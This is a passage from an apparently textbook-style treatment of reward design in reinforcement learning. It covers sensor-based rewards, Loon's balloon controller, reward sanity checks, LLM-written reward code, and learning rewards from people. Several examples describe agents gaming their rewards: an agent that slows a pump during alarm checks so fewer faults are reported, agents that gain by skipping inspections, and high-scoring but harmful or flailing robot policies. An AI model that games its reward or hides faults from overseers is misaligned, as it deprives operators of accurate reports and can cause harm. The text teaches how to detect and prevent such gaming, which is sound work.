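| Test brakes, then choose | 9 | 3 | 8.4 | 3 |

Robust optimisation selects the slow policy, whose worst result is 4. The brake test has the best average result, and domain randomisation can find it, but only if the agent remembers the outcome of the test. Without that memory, domain randomisation selects the fast policy, which does terribly on wet floors.

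The cautious robot earns 2.6 fewer points per trip than one that tests its brakes, and the gap can be much larger. If the designer adds an icy floor on which every moving robot crashes, the policy with the best worst case is to stay in the charging dock. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that robust solutions tend to be too conservative, and they mention "soft-robust" methods as a less cautious alternative.

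Domain randomisation avoids this extreme, but the policy it favours depends on how often each condition appears in training. If the simulator makes half the floors wet, the fast policy averages −5 and the slow one 5, which reverses their order. These frequencies determine how much a failure on a wet floor matters, just as a weight in the reward would, though the designer may think of them as technical settings. Wider variation also slowed learning for the bodies in the test suite.

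All three methods work best for changes that the designer anticipated. Gazi and colleagues describe health applications in which social and technological changes alter the variables themselves within a few years. A simulator built around one kind of wristband can't randomise over measurements from a device that doesn't exist yet. In such cases, designers have to revise the learning system between deployments.

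### Paying for the reading

In a POMDP, the reward $r(s, a)$ depends on the true state, including the parts that the agent can't observe. A simulator can compute this reward directly. On a real machine, the program that computes the reward usually has only the sensor readings $o$, so the agent trains on a reward that depends on $o$ instead of $s$.

A faulty sensor is more serious when it also supplies the reward than it is in the test suite, where faults affect the agent's observations but the simulator still scores the body's real movements. Suppose an office thermometer supplies both the observation and the reward, and it sticks at 23.5 °C. The agent then never receives the penalty for rooms above 24 °C, whatever it does. The policy with the highest return is to switch off the chiller and save electricity, and an agent that continues to learn will move towards it.

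Random errors that don't depend on the agent's actions often average out over many steps and mainly slow learning. Errors that the agent can influence are more dangerous. In the pump example, the designer can't observe faults directly and might subtract 10 from the reward whenever the alarm sounds, for an average penalty of 0.585 per morning. Suppose the alarm relies on a short vibration check, and the agent learns to slow the pump during that check. If the alarm then sounds on only 1% of mornings, the average penalty falls to 0.1. The pump is just as likely to be faulty, but the staff are alerted to fewer of the faults.

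An agent that can choose when to observe may also gain by observing less often. Ryabchenko and Mou's model avoids this problem because reward accumulates between observations and the agent receives the total at the next one. But many real incident logs contain only the damage that somebody found, so a reward computed from such a log improves when inspections become rarer. Each avoided inspection also saves 10.

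A reward based on sensor data does not penalize harm that no sensor records. Camera images used to score a robot's work don't show how hard the gripper presses, and a reward without a wear measurement doesn't account for damage to the pump's bearings. Better inference does not solve this. An agent might predict from past temperatures and loads exactly when the bearings will fail, but it would still have no incentive to slow the pump down unless the failure affected something else in the reward.

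### Steering a balloon through uncertain winds

Loon's balloon controller combined these methods in a working product. Loon, a sister company of Google that closed in 2021, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. Each balloon had to stay near a station on the ground but could only rise, descend or do nothing, so it had to find an altitude where the wind blew in a useful direction. Choosing one of these actions every three minutes gives 3⁹⁶⁰ possible plans for two days.

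In *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022), the winds are the hidden state. The agent has forecasts for every altitude but can measure the true wind only where the balloon is. The system combines the two with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that uses nearby measurements to estimate an unknown value and its uncertainty. If the balloon measures a forecast error at 17 kilometres, for example, the estimate for 17.5 kilometres changes more than the estimate for 19 kilometres. The agent receives the estimated winds above and below the balloon, with their uncertainty, as a compact substitute for a belief about the whole wind field.

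Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, based the reward on the balloon's horizontal distance Δ from its station, in kilometres:

$$r(\Delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta \le 50 \\ c_{\text{cliff}} \cdot 2^{-(\Delta - 50)/100} & \text{if } \Delta > 50 \end{cases}$$

The reward drops sharply from 1 to the constant $c_{\text{cliff}}$ at the edge of the circle, then halves with every further 100 kilometres. A distant balloon therefore earns more reward as it moves closer, which it would not if the reward outside the circle were zero. Another term discourages excessive power use, because at night the pump shares a battery with the communications equipment.

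The agent can collect the reward outside the circle at every step without ever entering the circle, so this reward is not a potential-based bonus. Suppose $c_{\text{cliff}}$ is 0.4. A balloon that stays 60 kilometres away forever earns about 0.37 per step. A balloon that spends 30% of its time inside the circle and the rest 350 kilometres away earns about 0.34, even though it is the only one of the two that enters the circle. A small enough constant would reverse the order but give a distant balloon weaker guidance.

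Inside the circle, the formula gives a balloon the same reward 1 kilometre from the station as 49 kilometres away. Candido, who was Loon's chief technology officer, writes in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that service is more stable the closer a balloon stays. The thesis *Machine Learning Methods for Planning and Control of Stratospheric Balloons* found that flying around the target could earn more reward than flying through it, and that policies that flew around it performed worse in unfamiliar winds. The thesis addressed this with a reward that favours the centre.

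### Training and flight results

The agent trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours in Loon's own simulator. The team added random noise to historical wind data, a form of domain randomisation, so that the agent would encounter many plausible winds. In flight, a safety layer surrounded the trained network.

The baseline was StationSeeker, a controller that Loon's engineers had refined over many years. AI Business, citing the paper, reported that in simulation the learned controller kept balloons within 50 kilometres of their target 55.1% of the time, compared with 40.5% for StationSeeker, a difference of about three and a half hours a day. In a first flight over Peru in July 2019, its balloon stayed consistently closer to the target than a nearby balloon controlled by StationSeeker.

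The main test took place over the equatorial Pacific and lasted 39 days, with nearly 3,000 flight hours under the learned controller. A set of notes on the paper, *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL* (2020), gives the results:

| Measure | Learned controller | StationSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 79% | 72% |
| Power use while in range | 29 W | 33 W |
| Time to return after leaving | 3.3 hours | 5.0 hours |

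StationSeeker tended to head straight for the centre, overshoot and have to turn back. The learned controller drifted more passively and saved power for when it left the circle. This matches its reward, which gives nothing extra for reaching the centre.

Both controllers did better in flight than in simulation, probably because of where they flew. Candido writes that Loon chose a location where StationSeeker was known to perform superbly. The lead over such a strong rival is impressive, but the 79% is weak evidence about performance in other regions. In *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, a commentary on the paper, Osprey points out that equatorial winds vary with altitude in a way that suits this task for only months at a time, and that the system might struggle elsewhere.

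### A planner with a corrected forecast

Bellemare and colleagues had argued that uncertain winds and the need for quick decisions ruled out conventional control methods. Five years later, a planning method that needs no training beat their controller in simulation. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses a model of the balloon to plan its movements 12 hours ahead. The program carries out the first 72 minutes of the plan, takes new measurements and plans again.

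Over 10,000 simulated two-day flights, the planner kept the balloon in range 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the learned controller. These figures come from a public simulator, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. The planner also scored higher on the learned controller's own reward, 513 points to 426, although it was optimising a different objective. The reward formula therefore can't explain why the learned controller spent less time in range. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that its network was too limited or its training incomplete, but they could not determine which from their experiments.

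Adapting during the flight mattered most. The planner did better with a single column of winds, corrected by recent measurements, than with the full forecast of winds across space and time. Combining the two was only slightly better than using the corrected column alone. Frequent replanning also helped, and a planner that waited nearly ten hours between plans lost its advantage over the learned controller.

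The planner treats the estimated winds as certain, so it may choose an altitude where the wind is ideal but uncertain over one where the balloon has just measured a slightly worse wind. When Pasetsky and colleagues increased the errors in the forecast, the planner's advantage over the learned controller shrank, and it disappeared at about three times the usual error. One possible reason is that the learned controller's input caps extreme wind speeds, which may keep its network in conditions similar to those in its training. The team proposes that future planners use the uncertainty that the Gaussian process already calculates for each wind estimate.

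## Checking and revising a reward function

A designer can find many flaws in a reward function before training an agent on it, using only the formula and a few imagined trajectories. These checks should come first because they take less time than a failed training run, which also leaves it unclear whether the reward or the learning algorithm was at fault. Other flaws appear only in the behaviour of a trained policy. The designer then has to revise the reward, and repeated revision has its own risks.

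### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues put together eight checks for reward functions and applied them to the driving papers they reviewed. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a warning to look more closely.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Some terms guide behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Write the true reward and the shaping separately, or drop the shaping |
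| 2. Preference order | People agree that one trajectory is better, but the other has the higher return | Change the reward to match |
| 3. Indifference point | The reward makes a gamble worthwhile that people would refuse | Set penalties by the risk people accept |
| 4. Learnable loophole | Trained agents misbehave in a way that earns reward | Remove the incentive |
| 5. Missing outcome | Something people care about has no term | Add a term |
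| 6. Redundant outcome | Two terms measure the same thing | Count it once |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until the agent did well | Use observed behaviour only to measure outcomes better or to tune separate shaping |
| 8. Incomplete description | The discount factor, time step, ending conditions or part of the reward is missing | Write everything down, with reasons |

Of the 13 papers that clearly used shaping, Knox and colleagues examined eight in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it could change the best policy, although forms of shaping that leave the best policy unchanged have existed since 1999. Most of the eight also judged their policies by some measure other than the return. If such a policy collides often, a reader can't tell whether it was trained badly or the reward encouraged the collisions.

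The loophole check is the only one that needs a trained agent. The designer takes a trajectory with odd behaviour, writes a second version that removes the oddity and changes as little else as possible, and computes both returns. If the odd version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. One team trained cars for a racing game with a reward that subtracted points for distance from the middle of the track. The cars always tried to stay in the middle, which kept them off the best racing line.

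### A crash or a parked car

To test whether the reward functions ranked outcomes as people would, Knox and colleagues imagined two trips. In one, the car drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. Nine of the reward functions were described in enough detail to compute both returns, and seven of those gave the higher return to the trip that ends in a crash.

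The reward function in the 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator can give a higher score to a car that crashes than to one that stays parked. It gives one point for each metre of progress, with smaller terms for speed and for straying onto the pavement or into the other lane. It also subtracts 0.00002 times the increase in collision damage, which Knox and colleagues list on a scale from 0 to 1. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway earns about 500 points for progress and loses at most 0.00002 for the damage, while a parked car earns nothing.

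### The risk that a reward makes worthwhile

A reward can rank the parked car above the crash and still encourage reckless driving, because real policies only crash sometimes. The third check therefore asks how often a car may crash before parking becomes the better choice. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 if it succeeds and −50 if the car crashes halfway, while parking earns 0. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking have equal returns when

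$$0 = 100\,p - 50\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p = 1/3$. Driving is worthwhile under this reward unless more than two trips in three end in a crash. One successful trip and two half-finished ones cover 20 kilometres, so the reward accepts a crash every 10 kilometres. In general,

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

where $p/(1-p)$ is the number of successful trips for each crash and the half is the distance covered on the trip that fails.

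Even after the penalty is raised from 50 to 1,000, the reward still favours driving if the car crashes less than once every 105 kilometres. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres per crash, driving must be worthwhile only if the car completes about 100,000 successful trips for each failure. With 100 points for success, this requires a penalty of about 10 million.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with estimated crash rates for American drivers. None of the rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, whose crash rate the researchers estimated from teenage crash rates and the extra risk from alcohol. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would score higher by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine rewards comes from the racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody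 should hold it to real-world standards. The estimates are rough, but the gap is so large that they could be far off without changing the result.

One objection is that a crash penalty of 10 million would stop the agent from learning. An agent that still crashes on one trip in ten would lose about a million points per trip on average, so staying parked would be its better option, and it would never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use a lower penalty as temporary shaping and raise it as the agent improves.

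In the example, if a share $q$ of trips ends in a crash, driving earns more reward than parking only while the penalty is below $100(1-q)/q$. That limit is 900 when one trip in ten fails and 99,900 when one in a thousand fails. The designer can raise the penalty to its full value as crashes become rarer, keeping it below the limit at each stage, but always judge the finished policy by the full penalty. A lenient early penalty makes sense in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody, but not on a public road, where a car that crashes on one trip in ten should stay parked.

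### Scoring a reward against an expert's ranking

The driving tests work because everyone agrees about crashes. In other tasks, the designer may need an expert to say which trajectories are better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns these judgments into a score called the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. The expert ranks a set of trajectories, or mixtures of them, and the designer ranks the same set by return. For every pair that the expert compared, the designer then checks whether the two rankings agree:

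$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the ranking by return, and $Y_0$ the number tied only in the expert's ranking. The coefficient ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose a safe trip earns 10, parking earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then earns 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car, while an expert would rank it below. The two rankings of these four cases agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

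Computing the coefficient requires only the ranking of trajectories, not a formula for the true objective. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the coefficient unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping if the trajectories start from the same states. Designers can therefore compare reward functions whose formulas look very different.

The score is only as informative as the trajectories in the set. If the crash penalty in the example rises from 50 to 91, the car that crashes on one trip in ten averages −0.1, the rankings match and the coefficient is 1. But the reward function still ranks driving above parking for a car that crashes on 9% of its trips. Only a comparison with a much safer car would expose the problem, so the designer should include comparisons near the level of risk that matters.

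In the paper's user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the simulated creature that needs food and water. They saw a ranking of 12 trajectories that was presented as an expert's but came from the task's own score. With only the formulas and this ranking, they picked in 65% of cases the reward that trained better agents. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when a plot of the rankings was added. Three participants made no mistakes even without the coefficient.

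Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, with an expert's choice for each pair and each clip's return under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five practitioners' rewards.

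The difference is large, but the groups were tiny. Results in the group without the coefficient varied so much that one person's reward must account for nearly all of its successful landings. People who saw the coefficient reported a workload about 30% lower, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also developed a version of the coefficient that a program can maximise to learn the reward from the expert's choices. Their study assumed that the eight terms covered everything that mattered. If a term is missing, tuning the weights of the others may not fix the ranking.

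### What trial and error does to a reward

Most designers work by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, and change the reward if they dislike what the agent does. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward this way. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done the same.

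Repeated tuning can fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the food-and-water task and ranked them by how well the trained agents did. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, so a reward's place in one was almost no help in predicting its place in the other. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect in most comparisons.

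They also watched 30 experts at work, more than half of them PhD students. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

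In Booth and colleagues' study, the obvious reward was 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and any of the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the experts added shaping, and on average they tried about four different rewards. The researchers checked for overfitting among the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. For 15 of them (68%), a discarded reward did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. For one participant, one of these algorithms achieved about 28 steps without hunger per run with a discarded reward and almost none with the final one.

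Of the 30 experts' reward functions, 83% had the right optimal policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but 53% failed to encode the task when they were in opposite corners. The experts may never have tested their rewards on the harder layout, because the program placed the food and water at random for each new agent.

### Judging each step instead of the sum

Booth and colleagues traced most of these failures to the experts' habit of ranking states by how desirable they looked, when an agent maximises the sum over all its steps. One participant explained that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and thirst was worse than hunger. The numbers follow that order:

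| State | Reward that states the task | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under the participant's reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away. The agent earns 0.3 for each step there, or 2.7 in total. If it arrives without getting thirsty, it can eat for about ten steps at 1 point each before thirst returns. It then walks back hungry and thirsty for nine steps at −1 each. The round trip earns about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. More often than not, though, the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food. Staying at the water earns up to 0.3 per step, and 0.17 even if the agent is thirsty a tenth of the time.

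Only about 30% of the experts talked about how rewards add up, and noticing a problem did not always prevent it. One expert said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for that state. This function failed when food and water were far apart.

The study covers one small task with a known objective, so its percentages may not apply to other tasks. The mistake is still easy to make elsewhere, and a designer can catch it by adding up the reward for a whole trajectory in which the agent does the wrong thing. Booth and colleagues also recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the agent learn. Tuning the learning version by trial and error is then ordinary engineering, because the other version stays fixed and the designer can use it to check whether the changes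 helped.

### Language models that write reward code

Since 2023, researchers have handed much of this trial and error to language models. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of its simulator, without the existing reward. Their program then repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes 16 reward functions as Python code.
2. A standard algorithm trains a policy with each one that runs.
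3. The program scores every policy with a *fitness function*, a separate measure of success at the task, and keeps the reward whose policy did best.
4. The language model receives that reward, its score and a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, trying up to 400 rewards in total. This is practical only in a fast simulator. The best reward found this way outperformed the one written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Removing the record of individual terms lowered the average score by 28.6% on the nine tasks where the team tested this.

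One example in the paper is a reward for turning an object with a robot hand. The first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which encouraged the hand to keep away. A later version fixed this with a term that grows as the fingertip gets closer. Another revision added a penalty for turning the object too fast, but the penalty is mistakenly greatest just above the speed limit and falls to less than 1% of that value one unit higher. A hand that breaks the limit can therefore avoid most of the penalty by turning the object even faster. A person who tried two speeds in the formula would notice this in a minute. The search scores only the resulting policies, so it can keep a faulty term if the policy scores well.

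The method separates the two rewards as Booth and colleagues recommend. The fitness function defines the task, and the generated code helps the agent learn. The method still needs to be given a fitness function, which on these tasks came with the benchmark. When Ma and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run, they also tried replacing the score with a person's written comments. A large majority of 20 users preferred the resulting gait, which was slower but steadier, to the one with the best score.

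Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, found two frequent faults in the rewards that language models generate for grid puzzles. In one, the model misinterprets the simulator's variables. In the other, small bonuses add up until they outweigh the reward for reaching the goal, as the progress bonus did for the simulated bicycle that rode in a loop.

One program trains an agent briefly, then compares its return with its success rate. If the agent rarely succeeds but earns a high return, it is probably collecting shaping bonuses without finishing the task. A low return with few successes suggests that the bonuses are too weak. The program sends this diagnosis to a language model and requests a new version of the reward function. On a puzzle where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% with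 this method.

Much of this gain may come from better instructions. Wang and colleagues also gave the language model a full description of the simulator and a list of common faults before its first attempt. They compared these first attempts with revised rewards for three language models on two puzzles, and found no reliable benefit from revision in any of the six comparisons. Designers who use a language model should probably improve its instructions before building a complicated revision loop.

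Comparing rewards after short training runs can also favor the wrong one. An unskilled agent rarely reaches the situations in which two rewards differ, so the comparison is mostly noise. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore copied a partly trained agent, continued training each copy with a different reward, and repeated the comparison at later stages. On a simulated task with a robot arm and a cabinet, a reward with frequent hints helped early on, and a reward closer to the real goal did better later. Switching between them after a short warm-up raised the final success score from 0.02 to 0.16. No single schedule worked best for every set of rewards written by language models.

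### Comparing the methods on equal terms

By 2026 there were many variants of this loop, each tested in its own paper with its own tasks and training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), an October paper from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduced a benchmark called BIRD to compare the variants fairly. BIRD splits every method into the same five stages: write candidate rewards, screen them for errors, train policies, evaluate the results and select what to revise next.

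The team compared six published methods on up to 21 simulated tasks. Five of them trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained only four. A method called REvolve, which develops several groups of rewards side by side, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. The others were hard to tell apart. The team then switched 30 design choices on and off, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the last version
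- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by success at the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation

Many of the more elaborate ideas, including several of the team's own, made little difference. A small search over simple choices produced two new methods that ranked first and second overall, even when the team left out the tasks it had used to develop them.

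The team also measured how far each round's best reward was from the one supplied with the benchmark, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in 10. This distance did not predict how well a reward's policy scored. The loop is useful for finding rewards that train successful policies, but it shouldn't give a designer confidence that the revised code describes the task more accurately.

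### High scores and strange movements

The team also checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips and judged whether the robot had completed its task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

Of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's reward. Raters judged all nine unnatural, and the paper describes such policies as flailing. To test whether the learning algorithm was at fault, the team wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the learned ones. The fault therefore lay in the benchmark's reward, which a person had written and the search had optimized.

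Two raters are too few to measure fine differences in taste, and these two often disagreed about naturalness on other tasks. On the humanoid they hardly differed, giving the lowest mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings. Few people would call hopping backwards a normal walk, so other raters would probably have given similar marks.

In one benchmark, a simulated assistive robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it at one point pressed the arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. A second reward in the benchmark, meant to reflect the patient's preferences, gave this policy a poor score, but the benchmark did not use that reward to measure success.

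Video alone would not reliably catch such a policy. The raters' judgments of completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores on simple robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on the assistive tasks. Some of the methods replace a score with a model that rates video frames, and on high-scoring policies this model's ratings were further from the benchmark than the human ratings. The force is invisible on camera, but the simulator records it, so a designer can give the judge this data or limit the force with a constraint.

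## Learning the reward from people

People can often recognise or demonstrate good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. For example, a simulated humanoid can earn a high score by hopping backwards, but anyone who watches it for a few seconds can tell that something is wrong. Instead of writing the reward by hand, a designer can infer it from human choices, demonstrations or ratings. The learned reward function is called a *reward model*, and the agent trains on it as it would on any other proxy reward.

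Learning a reward from people helps most with qualities that no sensor measures, such as a neat fold in a shirt, and with trade-offs that people make but can't state. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example of such a trade-off, because it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should weigh the different aims. People can also teach a goal that has no score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes agents that learned to keep level with the other cars in a racing game whose score rewards overtaking. Learning adds little when a meter already records the quantity, as with electricity use.

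### Demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. There are usually infinitely many such rewards.

Suppose a driver pays a $5 toll to save ten minutes. This shows that a minute is worth at least 50 cents to the driver, but not whether it is worth 60 cents or $6. The difference doesn't matter to an agent on the same road, but it does in a city where $5 saves only two minutes, because the toll is then worth paying at $6 a minute but not at 60 cents. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists two further sources of ambiguity. Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes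 the best policy, and a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the one observed.

More varied evidence narrows the range of rewards that fit people's behaviour. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that two rewards produce the same optimal behaviour in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that, for one class of problems, observing two agents with the same reward but different discounting or dynamics can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

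The algorithm also needs a model of how people turn their goals into actions. A common one assumes that they choose better trajectories more often, but not always:

$$P(\tau) \propto e^{\beta R(\tau)}$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory τ, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If the model is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong too. Suppose the free road has a one-in-ten chance of a 20-minute jam, so paying the toll saves two minutes on average. A driver who hates uncertainty pays the $5. An algorithm that ignores attitudes to risk will infer that a minute is worth at least $2.50, and its agent will pay $25 to save ten minutes on a road that never jams.

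Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most algorithms assume indifference to risk and a constant discount factor, and that people often show neither. They cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them. Learning the model of behaviour together with the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the data always fit the explanation that the driver intended every wrong turn.

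### Comparisons

Some tasks are too hard to demonstrate. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) gives the example of simulated bodies with many joints and no human shape. People can't steer these bodies or score each movement, but they can watch two clips and say which is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents this way on Atari games and simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach some new behaviours.

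The standard model of such choices is the *Bradley-Terry* formula, which applies the earlier assumption to two options:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}$$

People choose a trajectory 88% of the time if its return is 2 points higher than the alternative's, 73% if it is 1 point higher, and 50% if the returns are equal. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If they choose A over B 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the fitted returns differ by 2 and 1. The model then predicts that they would choose A over C 95% of the time, although nobody compared the two.

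The formula estimates the size of a difference in reward from how often people disagree, so unanimous answers provide little information about it. Because everyone prefers a parked car to a crash, the data show that the difference is large, but not whether the crash penalty should be 100 or 10 million. Only comparisons that involve a small risk of a crash can narrow down the penalty.

Short clips cause another problem because people also consider what would happen after the clip ends. Suppose two cars each drive for ten seconds and lose 10 points for time, but one ends up on the road to its destination and the other in a dead end. Their returns are equal, yet people prefer the first clip. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which differences in what would happen next predicted people's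 choices between clips better than the sum of rewards did. Comparing whole trajectories avoids much of this problem but makes it harder to work out which steps people liked.

### A written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward is also a human choice, so an algorithm can learn from it as it does from other choices. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer pictures only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later encounters lava.

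The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they are designing for. Each trajectory has a list of *features*, such as the number of grass squares crossed, and a reward is a set of weights on them. The robot's belief about the true weights $w$, given the written weights $\tilde w$, is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w)$$

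Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average feature totals that the robot would collect in the design environment by following the written reward, and $w \cdot \tilde\phi$ is the true return of that behaviour if $w$ is right. $P(w)$ is the belief about $w$ before seeing the written reward, and β measures the designer's skill. The divisor $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

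Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every square, and on the design map it can take either a path of four squares, two of them grass, or a detour of eight dirt squares. The designer writes a reward that sends the robot on the detour. If grass has no extra penalty, the two routes are worth −4 and −8, and a designer with β = 1 would choose the detour only 2% of the time. If each grass square has an extra penalty of 3 points, the routes are worth −10 and −8, and the designer would choose the detour 88% of the time. A robot that initially thought both possibilities equally likely is now 98% sure that grass has the extra penalty.

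The agent has learned nothing about lava. The design map contains none, so the agent would cross zero lava squares under any reward the designer could have written, and the weight on lava cancels out of the inference. If the agent considered lava weights of +20 and −20 equally likely before it saw the designer's reward, it still considers them equally likely afterwards.

Now the robot can reach a target through five squares, one of them lava, or around it through nine squares of dirt. The direct path is worth +15 or −25, an average of −5, while the detour is worth −9. A robot that maximises the average drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards, so it takes the detour.

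They tested this on simulated maps that had no lava during design and 5% lava afterwards. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, and also when it received only 50 raw numbers per square, none of which the designer had linked to lava. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target. In another test, two sensors agreed about every square on the design map but disagreed about lava, which one sensor read as a target. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

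Worst-case planning also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. If the new square held gold, the robot would drive around that too. The experiments used simple maps and rewards that were weighted sums, with no human designers. The method protects only against situations the designer didn't consider. If engineers watched a noisy delivery robot on the design map but forgot about the neighbours, the inference would count the robot's route as evidence that they wanted that route.

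The robot can also ask the designer about new environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same inference to search for environments where the designer's answer would reveal the most about the true reward. The designer then revises the reward so that it works there too. In a simplified lane-merging task, with simulated designers and with robotics experts, this method found harder test cases and improved the reward faster.

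### Correcting a reward only where it overpays

When a written reward is mostly right, people may need to correct only a few steps. The method of Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, *preference-based reward repair*, keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction $g$:

$$r(s, a, s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the current reward and collects trajectories from it and from a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. People compare trajectories from the two policies, and the algorithm fits $g$ to all their choices so far.

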